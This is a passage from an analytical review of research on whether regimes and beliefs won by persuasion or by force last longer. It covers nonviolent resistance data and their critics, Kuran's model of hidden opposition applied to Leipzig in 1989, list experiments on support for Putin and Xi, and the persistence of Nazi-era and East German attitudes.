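These figures don't separate the effects of persuasion from those of force. The Bolsheviks and the Chinese communists spent decades winning people over while also shooting them, both in large numbers, so we can't tell how long either regime would have lasted by persuasion or force alone.

Levitsky and Way find that party-based regimes with revolutionary origins collapsed at less than half the annual rate of other party-based regimes. This is evidence that the route to power matters. The difference seems to come from what rulers build and destroy on the way to power, or soon afterwards.

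Levitsky and Way argue that the most important steps involve force. Belief matters mainly among leaders and officers, because it makes them willing to take risks and to fire on crowds. It also seems to fade sooner than the means of coercion. They judge that elite unity decays fastest, as threats recede and the founding generation dies, and that ambition and patronage then replace ideology. Surveillance, party control of the army and the weakness of organised opposition last much longer. They draw this pattern mostly from Mexico and the Soviet Union, the two oldest cases, so it is a historical judgement and not a measured rate.

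Kwame Nkrumah's party, which governed Ghana from independence in 1957, had not fought its way to power and had not created the country's army. Nkrumah tried to place political commissars and party cells in the army, and the officers' resistance contributed to the coup that overthrew him in 1966. More than half a century ago, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that ruling parties that gain control easily usually wither, while those that endure a long struggle last. Nkrumah's fall fits this pattern, though a single case cannot establish it. It also suggests that a party that wins power by persuasion may be vulnerable because it may not have persuaded the army.

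Data on autocracies are also limited in what they can show about persuasion. Geddes and her colleagues count an elected leader's rule as autocratic only from the point when he changes the rules to limit competition. They date this change in Venezuela to between 2002 and 2005, some years after Hugo Chávez won the presidency. A leader who wins office through popular enthusiasm and loses the next election never enters the data, even though voters have completely undone his power within a few years. The elected leaders who do appear have already begun to use their popular support to gain control over their opponents, so their record cannot show how long support lasts on its own.

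## What follows victory by nonviolent and by violent campaigns

Studies of resistance campaigns include some of the popular leaders missing from lists of autocracies, because they start from groups trying to take power, armed or unarmed, and trace what happened to the country afterwards. The best known, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and concluded that nonviolent campaigns won more often than violent ones and left more durable democracies behind. Other researchers dispute the first conclusion, and the second is harder to interpret than it looks.

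### Counting campaigns and victories

Chenoweth and Stephan's opening chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, defines a campaign as a continuing series of visible actions with a political aim and recognisable leaders. They focused on attempts to bring down a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They took most of the violent campaigns from databases of civil wars and insurgencies, one of which includes only conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths. For nonviolent campaigns, they searched the literature on social movements, checked each case against other sources and asked experts which campaigns were missing.

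A campaign counts as nonviolent if it relied mainly or entirely on methods such as strikes, boycotts, sit-ins and protests. Violent methods include bombing, shooting and wrecking infrastructure, so the dataset groups force and sabotage together. It leaves out military coups and ordinary electioneering. Nonviolent resistance combines persuasion with coercion. Organisers persuade people to join, but a general strike then hurts the government until it gives way. The comparison is still useful because an unarmed movement depends on willing supporters far more than a guerrilla band does.

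A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and its own actions helped bring that about. The Greek resistance to Nazi occupation fails the second test, since the Germans left because the Allies were winning the war. By this standard, Stephan and Chenoweth (2009), in a short piece also called *Why Civil Resistance Works*, put the success rate at 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth later gave Diplomatic Courier rounder figures of 50% and 25% for the years to 2015. Secession campaigns are the exception, since none of the nonviolent ones succeeded and only four of the 41 violent ones did.

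### How a crowd brings down a ruler

Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mainly by how many people take part. Joining a boycott takes less courage, training and commitment than joining an insurgency, and fewer people have moral objections to it. A large and varied movement can disrupt more of the economy and is more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

The Philippines is one of their main examples. Communist guerrillas had spread to every region of the country without coming close to power. In 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in an election that independent monitors disputed. His opponent, Corazon Aquino, led a rally of two million people, and Filipinos went on strike, boycotted the state media and pulled their money out of state-controlled banks. When part of the army rebelled, unarmed civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded the rebels' barracks to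 shield them from loyal troops. American helicopters then flew Marcos out.

Repression can also backfire. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred unarmed protesters in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor. A British cameraman filmed the massacre, and his footage caused outrage abroad that helped the independence movement.

Defections also carry a risk, however, because the soldiers who change sides keep their weapons and the new government owes its position partly to them. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* gives the military's choices as one reason such revolts have mixed long-term results. In Egypt, the army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in February 2011, then overthrew his elected successor in July 2013. Yet the United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2022) judged that Egypt had been "primed for democracy"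 because a nonviolent uprising had started its transition.

### Democracy and civil war after the campaign

Bartkowski (2017), an adviser at the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, which supports research on civil resistance, collected the figures that Chenoweth and Stephan gave for the aftermath:

| | After nonviolent campaigns | After violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy five years after a success | 57% | 6% |
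| Democracy five years after a failure | 35% | 4% |
| Civil war within ten years | 28% | 42% |

These figures come from the 2011 book. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables in April 2026, so the exact values may need revising.

Countries where a nonviolent campaign failed were almost nine times as likely to be democracies five years later as countries where a violent one failed. Bartkowski suggests that civil resistance promotes democracy even in defeat, but nonviolent campaigns may also tend to arise in countries that are already closer to democracy. Among countries with nonviolent campaigns, winning is associated with a rise in the share of democracies from 35% to 57%, a much smaller difference than the one between successful violent campaigns (6%) and successful nonviolent ones (57%). The civil war figures raise a similar problem, since many of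 the countries with violent campaigns had just been through a war and were full of weapons.

In *Fresh carnations or all thorn, no rose?*, Rivera and Gleditsch (2013) reached a similar result about transitions from autocracy. Nonviolent protest made a change to democracy substantially more likely, especially when international conditions were favourable. Violent action was less effective against autocracies overall and made another autocracy relatively more likely to follow.

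*The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (Bayer, Bethke and Lambach, 2016) compared how long otherwise similar democracies lasted after emerging with or without nonviolent campaigns. According to a digest by the War Prevention Initiative, the study covered 112 democracies that replaced autocracies between 1955 and 2006, and nonviolent resistance during the transition cut the risk of breakdown by more than half. Median survival was 47 years after nonviolent campaigns and five years after violent ones. Bartkowski gives a median of nine years for transitions without resistance from below, such as those a ruling elite carries out itself. If breakdown rates were constant, these medians would mean that about 1.5% of surviving democracies broke down each year after nonviolent campaigns, 8% after transitions without resistance from below and 14% after violent campaigns.

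The 47-year figure is less certain than it sounds, because few of these democracies can have existed long enough to show directly what happens after four decades. One founded in 1989, for example, was only 17 years old in 2006. The finding that they break down less often is more reliable than any estimate of how long they last.

Revolutionary autocracies are unusually durable, while democracies that follow armed campaigns usually fail quickly, so violence seems to have opposite effects on the two kinds of regime. One plausible reason is that an armed movement leaves behind a small group of commanders who can rule without elections, or abolish elections if they lose.

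### Coalitions that agree only on their enemy

Bayer, Bethke and Lambach think that nonviolent movements teach habits of organisation that carry over into democratic politics. Mark Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton, is less optimistic. In *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution* (2013), he used two surveys to study who took part in Ukraine's Orange Revolution, the mass protests that overturned a rigged presidential election in 2004. Most participants were only weakly committed to the democratic ideals associated with the protests. They formed what Beissinger calls a negative coalition, united by hostility to the people in power but divided over basic policies.

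Beissinger contrasts such "urban civic" revolutions with the long peasant revolutions of earlier decades. Organisers of a rural insurgency may spend years building a disciplined movement, while an urban uprising can bring hundreds of thousands of people into a capital within days. A crowd that size can bring down a ruler, but it has had no time to settle what should come next. He therefore thinks instability may be inherent in winning this way. *The Revolutionary City* (2022) extends the argument to uprisings around the world.

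Ukraine's new leaders soon proved him right. In 2005 President Viktor Yushchenko dismissed his main ally, Prime Minister Yulia Tymoshenko. The following year he had to accept Viktor Yanukovych, who had benefited from the rigged vote, as prime minister. In 2010 Yushchenko won about 5% in the first round of the presidential election, and Yanukovych later won the presidency.

Opponents can also copy the method, and when both sides can mobilize large protests, neither can count on keeping what it won that way. Waging Nonviolence (2018) describes how a largely nonviolent movement helped bring down the Thai prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006, though an army coup finally removed him. For years afterwards, his "Red Shirt" supporters and their "Yellow Shirt" opponents took turns protesting in the streets, which badly damaged Thai politics.

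### What the critics dispute

Some critics object to how Chenoweth and Stephan classify campaigns as violent or nonviolent. The two researchers acknowledge that few movements are purely one or the other. East Timor's guerrillas, for example, kept their weapons until the end, but Chenoweth and Stephan credit the unarmed movement with the victory. The classification also affects the results for the aftermath. According to Bartkowski, civil war followed within ten years in 49% of cases where an armed group had fought alongside a nonviolent campaign for the same goals, compared with 27% where none had.

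Since groups choose their methods to fit their situation, nonviolent campaigns may also have faced easier opponents. Chenoweth and Stephan reply that their result holds when they account for the type of regime, its strength and its use of repression. They also point to places, such as East Timor, where unarmed resistance succeeded after armed resistance had failed. This comparison is helpful, but more than the method of resistance had changed. By the time the East Timorese voted for independence in 1999, an economic crisis and a mass uprising had driven out President Suharto, and his successor was under strong foreign pressure to settle the matter.

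A more serious difficulty is that failed protests are more likely to be missing from the data than failed insurgencies, because they leave fewer records. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) recounts that Fabrice Lehoucq found thirteen South American campaigns that the data omitted. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those (27%) had succeeded, about the same rate as for violent campaigns. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. Chenoweth and Stephan also note that many early defeats of violent groups go unrecorded. As a test, they assumed that half of the violent campaigns were failed nonviolent ones, and violence still was not more successful.

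Dworschak objects that this test ignores other differences between campaigns. He reran the eight statistical models behind the book's main claim. In the three that include all 323 campaigns, the estimated advantage of nonviolence is about four or more times its standard error, and researchers usually require a ratio of two. But the two models with the most variables can use only the 134 campaigns with complete data. In one, the estimate is 0.96 with a standard error of 0.53, a ratio of 1.8. The other also accounts for continent and decade, and its estimate is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.68, which is compatible with no advantage. Dworschak also found that adding one failed nonviolent campaign would, on average, overturn the main findings.

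Chenoweth and Stephan marked the 0.43 as highly significant, explaining in a footnote that nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when tested together. Testing them together makes some sense, because if nonviolent campaigns win by attracting more people, holding the number of participants constant removes much of the effect of nonviolence. But the joint test can't show that nonviolence has any effect apart from the number of participants.

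Researchers still disagree about whether nonviolent campaigns have an advantage. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude that Chenoweth and Stephan misreported some results and that comparisons between countries give no clear basis for a substantial nonviolent advantage. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth, in *Data Projects*, lists an August 2026 working paper with Stephan, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. The dispute is mostly about who wins, so it casts less doubt on the separate finding that democracies with nonviolent origins last longer.

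### Fewer victories since 2010

Even if unarmed campaigns once had a large advantage, they now win much less often. According to Chenoweth's figures, quoted in *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026), the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. The lab does not explain how it counted, and a stricter definition of victory might account for the difference.

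Dahl and colleagues tested whether such a fall could be due to chance. They used a newer dataset of campaigns with at least a thousand participants and allowed the effect of mass mobilisation to change between 1900 and 2019. They detected an increase in the likelihood of a transition to democracy only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with the strongest effect in the late 1990s. Changes in the movements, in where they arose or in the use of repression did not explain the pattern. Dahl and colleagues suspect that rulers' incentives and the international environment matter more.

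For most of the twentieth century, mobilisation made autocratic leaders more likely to lose office, even when democracy did not follow. After 2010 that effect also became too small to detect. The data end in 2019, before protests drove Sheikh Hasina from power in Bangladesh in 2024, and a few years without a clear effect don't prove that there is none. But rulers who lost public support seem to have been in less danger in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

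Many of the democracies that Bayer, Bethke and Lambach studied began during the favourable decades, when international conditions helped new democracies both begin and survive. Democracies founded by the same methods today may not last as long as those in the study.

### Removing a government and undoing a system

Beissinger's finding that the governments are weak is compatible with Bayer, Bethke and Lambach's finding that the democracies last long, because a government can fall while the system that produced it survives. In Poland the Solidarity movement helped end communist rule, and its leader, Lech Wałęsa, became president in 1990. Five years later voters replaced him with Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a former communist official. Solidarity lost the presidency, but the democracy remained in place. In a democracy that lasts 47 years and holds elections every four years, voters have eleven chances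 to remove whoever is in power.

A movement's breadth may make its government fragile but the resulting democracy durable. When a broad coalition wins, no single member is strong enough to take all the power, so they can all accept competitive elections as a compromise. Bethke and Jonathan Pinckney found that nonviolent resistance improves later democracies mainly through freedom of expression and freedom of association, both of which opponents need to vote the winners out.

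But this protection lasts only as long as the winners respect the rules. In 2016 the War Prevention Initiative called Tunisia, whose unarmed uprising had begun the Arab Spring, a success. Kais Saied won the presidency by a landslide in 2019, then suspended parliament in July 2021 and began to rule by decree. Survival figures for democracies also exclude popular victories that never produced a democracy. Huge, largely unarmed crowds brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979. The clerics who took power quickly created their own armed force, the Revolutionary Guards, and their regime still ruled forty years later.

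## When mass loyalty is pretended and collapses

Almost nobody expected the Shah of Iran to fall. In September 1977, sixteen months before he left the country, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to put the protests down. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) found that the French Revolution of 1789 and the Russian Revolution of February 1917 were also unexpected. He attributed the surprise to preference falsification, in which people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. If he is right, a regime can appear to have persuaded people it has only silenced, and its support may be much easier to undo than it looks.

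### A model of hidden opposition

In Kuran's model, each person decides whether to side publicly with the government or the opposition by weighing how other people will treat them and how uncomfortable it is to pretend. Each camp rewards its supporters with things like company and a sense of importance, and these rewards grow as the camp grows. Pretending is more uncomfortable the further a person's public position is from what they want. The model leaves out the hope of changing the country as a motive, because one person's choice hardly affects who governs.

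Let x measure what a person privately wants, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. Let S be the share of the population that the person expects to side with the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F and f are the rewards of belonging to the opposition and to the government's camp, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of open opposition at which they will join in, and the people who most want change have the lowest thresholds. Kuran also weights people by their influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region.

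### Ten people and one changed threshold

Suppose a country has ten equally influential people, A to J. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Threshold later | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

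At first A protests alone. B and C would each join if two people were already protesting, but only A is, so they stay at home. The government seems to have the support of nine people in ten, and this can go on for years.

Then the police beat up B's brother, and B's threshold drops from 2 to 1. B joins A. C joins after seeing two protesters, D after seeing three, E and F after seeing four, and G after seeing six. H and I follow. Only J stays loyal, because J would need to see ten other protesters and there are only nine other people. Public support for the government has fallen from 90% to 10%, although eight of the nine protesters want what they wanted before.

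A rumour could have had the same effect. If people had believed at the start that two others were already protesting, B and C would have come out and the rest would have followed. The original thresholds therefore allow two stable outcomes, one protester or nine, and which one occurs depends on how many others people expect to protest.

The amount of discontent does not reliably predict whether people will revolt. If everyone from B to J had a threshold of 2, the population would be much readier to revolt on average, but A would still protest alone. Kuran cites Snyder and Tilly, who found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was unrelated to the level of mass discontent.

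### Leipzig in 1989

East Germany's communist regime violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people in June 1953. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). On 4 September that year, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig. From 25 September, people in the city demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row. More than 300,000 turned out on 6 November, nine weeks after the gathering at the church. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990.

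We would expect this growth under Kuran's model if many people had been waiting for others to go first. He later argued in *Now out of Never* that Eastern Europeans had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility" by hiding their dislike. In *Who were ‘the people’?*, Dale quotes a Leipzig protester who walked into the crowd alone, saw the police and felt no fear.

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She treats them as an informational cascade, in which each crowd made public some of what people had known only separately about how bad the regime was. In Kuran's model, people learn that it is safe to express private views that stay the same, whereas in Lohmann's account they also learn something about the regime, so some of them may have changed their minds. If many did, the marches undid real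 loyalty as well as pretended loyalty, and we can't determine from turnout figures how much of each there was.

Crowd size alone can't explain the collapse either, since more people took part in the failed revolt of 1953 than in any of the Leipzig marches. On 9 October 1989 thousands gathered in Leipzig without any group organising them, and, according to the publisher's description of *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, the authorities made no attempt to crack down. The Chinese government had sent troops against protesters in Beijing only four months earlier. If the East German government had done the same, fewer people might have come the following Monday. Soviet leaders were also preoccupied with other problems. The New York Review of Books reports that on the day the Wall fell, the Politburo did not discuss Germany and instead heard about preparations for secession in the Baltic states.

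A survey taken afterwards has not settled why the protesters came. In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig, many of whom said they had believed that their own participation mattered. Opp concluded that protesters had overestimated their influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, and called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". Opp replied that one can still learn more about the protesters' attitudes from survey data than from her formal model.

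### Measuring opinions that people hide

To avoid hindsight, researchers have to measure hidden opinion while the regime is still in power, when an honest answer may be dangerous. A list experiment reduces the danger by asking people how many items on a list they support, without asking which ones. Researchers divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees three politicians, for example, and the other sees the same three plus the ruler. The difference between the groups' average answers is the share of people who support the ruler:

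support for the ruler = average count with the ruler − average count without the ruler

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 (*Is Putin's popularity real?*, 2017). In one January experiment, people shown a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same list plus Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that about 81% supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did. The gap between the two estimates was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that most of his support was sincere.

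They repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, after the poisoning and arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and then the invasion of Ukraine. This time the gaps were much larger. That could mean many more Russians had become afraid to criticise Putin, but Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, also ran placebo lists, which measured support for people about whom Russians had little reason to lie, such as Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. In the lists used for the table below, Putin appeared alongside past Russian and Soviet leaders, except in March 2021, when he appeared alongside foreign leaders such as Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela.

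| Survey | Putin, asked directly | Putin, from the list | Gap in points | Gap for a placebo figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 86% | 79% | 7 | 9 (Castro) |
| March 2021 | 63% | 44% | 19 | 22 (Castro) |
| June 2021 | 69% | 48% | 21 | 22 (Brezhnev) |
| June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 | 14 (Castro) |

Few Russians can have been pretending to admire Castro, so most of his gap probably comes from the method. People tend to undercount as a list gets longer, which researchers call artificial deflation. In the first three surveys, Putin's gap is no larger than the placebo's. In June 2022 it is 7 points larger, which is within the margin of error. When the researchers replaced the other politicians on the list with statements about everyday life, such as reading more than one newspaper a week, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

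Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they say they can't be definitive. Their conclusion assumes that the lists lower every politician's figures in a similar way. Navalny's results cast doubt on that assumption, because his support was close to 20% whether interviewers asked directly or used a list. If his list figures are also too low, he was more popular than people admitted, which is plausible because the state had just jailed him. But if the lists lower some politicians' figures more than others', these experiments can't establish anyone's popularity.

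The same problem affects research on China. Online surveys there in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 respondents each, combined direct questions with list experiments. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, while the list experiments put his support at between 65% and 70%. That gap of 24 to 29 points is only slightly larger than the 22 points found for Castro in Russia, so it may not be evidence of widespread fear. *Making the List* describes a 2012–13 list experiment by Wenfang Tang that found distrust only 4 points higher than direct questions had.

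Another result from the 2020 surveys is better evidence of fear. Among people who said they would not protest against the government, only 8% gave fear of the consequences as their reason when asked directly. The list experiments suggested that nearly 40% of all respondents were avoiding protests out of fear. Undercounting can't explain this difference because it would make the list figure too low. Careless answers might explain some of it, since random errors can push list estimates towards 50%.

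### Why nobody can identify the brittle regimes

East Germany shows that pretended loyalty can last a long time and then vanish quickly. After the last mass revolt, 36 years passed before the marches grew from about a thousand people to several hundred thousand in nine weeks. Kuran's model allows for both the long quiet and the sudden collapse. While few people protest, each person has good reason to stay quiet, and their silence keeps others quiet too. In the model, this silence does not weaken simply because time passes.

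Kuran proposed measuring a regime's brittleness by subtracting the push needed to start a revolution from the shift in public support it would bring, with both expressed as shares of the largest possible shift. If a cascade to 100% open opposition would start once people expected 20%, the measure is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. To calculate it, an analyst would need to know everyone's private preferences, which people are hiding. Publishing the result could also start the revolution by showing citizens how many others secretly agreed with them.

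Even complete information about the population might not be enough to predict whether a regime will fall. In Lohmann's example, ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three take part. Each person has a private cost of protesting, drawn at random between 0 and 1, where 1 is the value of a new regime, and joins if that cost is lower than the chance that their participation will be decisive. There are three self-fulfilling outcomes: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of about 3.6%, or each joins with a probability of about 28%. The regime's chance of falling is therefore zero, about 0.5% or about 57%, depending only on what the same ten people expect of each other.

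This flexibility makes the model hard to test. If a regime falls suddenly, we can say it had many hidden opponents, and if it survives, we can say they are still waiting. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to explore when such cascades become more likely, but a simulation can't reveal the thresholds of a real population.

A sudden collapse also doesn't prove that people had been pretending. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people may like a ruler more because they think he is popular. If so, a large protest could make him lose sincere supporters who had backed him partly because everyone else seemed to.

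### Support from fear and support from conviction

Fear gives people a reason to fake loyalty, while people whom a ruler has persuaded can say what they think. We should therefore expect loyalty to be false more often when it comes from fear. The model also implies that sincere supporters will be the last to leave. Kuran notes that some of the Shah's supporters in Iran held out at great personal risk even after he had been deposed.

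A few sincere supporters can also protect a government that most people secretly oppose. Suppose the government in the ten-person example had genuinely won over C and D, so that neither would ever protest. When B's threshold drops, B joins A, but E and F need four protesters and see only two. The revolt stops, with five people still hiding their opposition. If the government had instead won over H and I, who were already reluctant to protest, seven people would still have protested. A ruler who relies mainly on fear can therefore gain a great deal from persuading the people closest to rebelling.

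Kuran thinks this is one reason revolutionary governments indoctrinate even people who risked their lives for the revolution. Their leaders remember how quickly the last regime's support disappeared and fear that a movement against them could grow just as fast.

Persuasion can also produce pretended loyalty. The rewards in Kuran's model include friendship and social support, so someone surrounded by sincere believers may go along with them without any threat from the police. These followers could abandon a persuader as quickly as the crowds in Leipzig lost their fear.

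Sudden collapses such as those in Iran and East Germany are therefore a good reason to doubt that a regime has persuaded as many people as its rallies suggest, but they don't show how easily people abandon a ruler they sincerely believe in. If Frye and colleagues are right about Russia, millions of people there sincerely support Putin and could still want a ruler like him after he lost power.

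## How long beliefs planted by a regime survive it

Researchers estimate how long a regime's beliefs last by comparing people who grew up under it with similar people who didn't, often decades after it ended. Economists who did this for Nazi Germany and communist East Germany found that some of the beliefs each regime planted outlived it by decades, but those beliefs had not prevented its fall.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

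In 1996 and 2006 the German General Social Survey asked a representative sample of Germans seven questions about Jews, including whether Jews should have equal rights and how people would feel about a Jewish neighbour. People answered on a seven-point scale. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) analysed the answers of 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, in 264 towns and cities. They arranged the scale so that 7 was always the most antisemitic answer.

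They used two measures. The first was a person's average score on the seven questions. The second was whether the person was a committed antisemite, which they defined as answering 6 or 7 to three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their victim status for financial gain. About 4% of respondents met this strict definition. Milder hostility was much more common, and 21.5% opposed equal rights for Jews.

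About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, almost three times the share among people born after 1950 and more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. After adjusting for differences such as education, sex and size of town, Voigtländer and Voth found that the share was 5.8 percentage points higher in the 1930s generation than among everyone else, where it was 3.6%. The 1930s generation also averaged 0.35 points higher across all seven questions than other generations, who averaged 3.15. The gaps shrank to 3.9 percentage points and 0.20 points when the comparison was limited to other people born before 1950.

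Old age can't explain this, because people born before 1930 were older still and less often extreme. But those born in the 1920s had also spent much of their youth under the Nazis, and their average scores were high too. The women among them were more often committed antisemites, but the men were not. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own combat force, and died in the war. In support, they show that fewer men born in the 1920s survived in places that had seen more antisemitic activity.

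Nobody asked these questions in 1945, so we can't calculate what share of the original believers kept their views. The 10% might be nearly all of them or a small remnant. Some respondents may also have hidden their antisemitism, which became much less acceptable after the war. If younger Germans hid it more than older ones, the true gap between the generations is smaller than the measured one. The 1930s generation also spent its childhood amid war and defeat, which may have affected its views independently of indoctrination.

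### Schooling, radio and film

Nazi teaching put race into every subject. *Taught to hate* (2015), Voigtländer and Voth's shorter account of their research, quotes a mathematics exercise that called Jews aliens. It gave their number as 499,682 out of 66,060,000 inhabitants and asked for the percentage, which is less than 1%. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology.

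Voigtländer and Voth compared cities by their radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head to see which channel mattered most. The 1930s generation was no more antisemitic in cities with more radios and cinemas, and party membership made no detectable difference either. They conclude that schools and youth organisations probably mattered more, since these reached children everywhere.

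Voigtländer and Voth reached this conclusion by elimination, because every school taught the ideology and there were no unindoctrinated pupils to compare with. The generation born in the 1940s offers some further support. Many of them must have had the same parents as people born in the 1930s, but they started school after the Nazis had gone, and far fewer of them became committed antisemites. However, the 1930s group includes children born in 1939, who had hardly started school by the end of the war. Voigtländer and Voth reply that even preschool children show prejudice against outsiders, and cite the memoirs of Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader, who recalled daily nationalist instruction at the age of five or six.

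China provides a more direct test of whether schools can change political beliefs. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new textbooks, and some provinces switched earlier than others. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used the staggered timing to isolate the effect of the books:

effect = change between successive year groups where the books changed − change between the same year groups where they did not

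Suppose trust in officials rises by 8 points from one year group to the next in a province that has just switched to the new books, and by 3 points in provinces that haven't. The new books then account for 5 points, because trust would have risen by the other 3 anyway.

VoxEU's *curriculum and ideology*, a summary of the research, describes a survey of four year groups of elite university students from 29 provinces. Students who had studied the new textbooks were more likely to see China's political system as democratic and to trust government officials. They were also more sceptical of unrestrained markets. The government had wanted all these changes. The evidence that the students also behaved differently was mixed, so some may mainly have learned which opinions to express. Because the same party still governs China, the survey can't show whether these beliefs would survive the party's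 fall.

### Places that were already prejudiced

Several openly antisemitic parties stood in German national elections between 1890 and 1912. They never won much of the national vote, but their support exceeded 40% in some districts. In surveys from 1996 and 2006, nearly 8% of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of districts where these parties had done best, compared with a little over 2% in the third where they had done worst.

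Indoctrination also seems to have worked better in those places. In the model that Voigtländer and Voth use to test this, the extra share of committed antisemites in the 1930s generation, compared with other people in similar places, is roughly

excess in percentage points = 4.3 + 0.4 × v

where v is the percentage of votes that antisemitic parties had won before 1914. Where they had won nothing, the excess is 4.3 points. Where they had averaged 10% of the vote, it is 8.3 points, nearly twice as much. Nazi schooling therefore appears to have created some extremists even without an older local prejudice to build on, and many more where one existed.

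A persuader who tells people what they already half believe may have a much more lasting effect than one who promotes a new idea. If so, some of the longest-lasting beliefs may be ones the persuader didn't plant, and removing his influence would only return people to their old prejudices.

### East Germans and the role of the state

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist system in which the state managed most of the economy and provided for people's needs, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Ordinary Germans had not chosen their side of the border for its economic system, so a difference in their views after reunification could show how communism had changed people's preferences.

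Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for how much they stood to gain from them. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans' views were gradually becoming more like West Germans', and the researchers calculated that the gap would close in one to two generations. If a generation is 25 years, that means between 2015 and 2040.

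That calculation may have been too optimistic, because the gap was still there 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. This may be because the people who changed their minds easily did so first.

Communist propaganda may not have caused the difference. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, the surveys asked whether the state or the private sector should be responsible for people's financial security. Someone whose state has always provided a job and a pension may simply have got used to it. The two parts of the country may also have differed before 1945, but an old regional difference would not easily explain why the gap was widest among those who had lived longest under communism.

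Wanting a larger welfare state is different from wanting the old rulers back. East Germans could hold this view while voting freely in a united Germany, and many people who never lived under communism share it. A regime's influence on what people want from government can therefore last for decades without giving its former leaders any power.

### How beliefs reach people born later

A belief can outlast the people who first held it only if somebody passes it on. Suppose only parents do so, and they pass on half of the regime's effect to their children. A 10-point effect in the first generation would fall to 5 points in the second and 2.5 in the third. It would last much longer only if it were also reinforced by neighbours, schools or institutions.

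Parents can also counter what a regime teaches their children. Heck wrote that children born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their own opposition, and that few were. If he was right, dissenting families protected some children but were too few to protect a generation.

Neighbours matter because, as in Kuran's model, a view is more rewarding to express where many others share it. Voigtländer and Voth found that in towns where the 1930s generation contained the most extremists, people born after 1945, and even those born after 1975, were more antisemitic than pre-1914 election results would predict. They call this an echo effect. The younger people could have learned these views from parents, neighbours or local teachers, and we can't tell which from the surveys. Even East Germans born after reunification differ from West Germans of the same age in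 how much redistribution they want.

Institutions can shape habits over a much longer period, at least in theory. *Persistence* (Voth, 2020), a survey of this research, describes work by Putterman and Weil on why countries with a long history of government tend to be richer. Most people in the Americas descend from people who lived elsewhere in 1500, so the history of their territory differs from that of their ancestors. The ancestors' history predicted income much better, which suggests that people carry useful habits with them. In a more direct test, however, Lowes and colleagues found that descendants of people who had lived under the Kuba kingdom in central Africa were no more honest than people from other areas.

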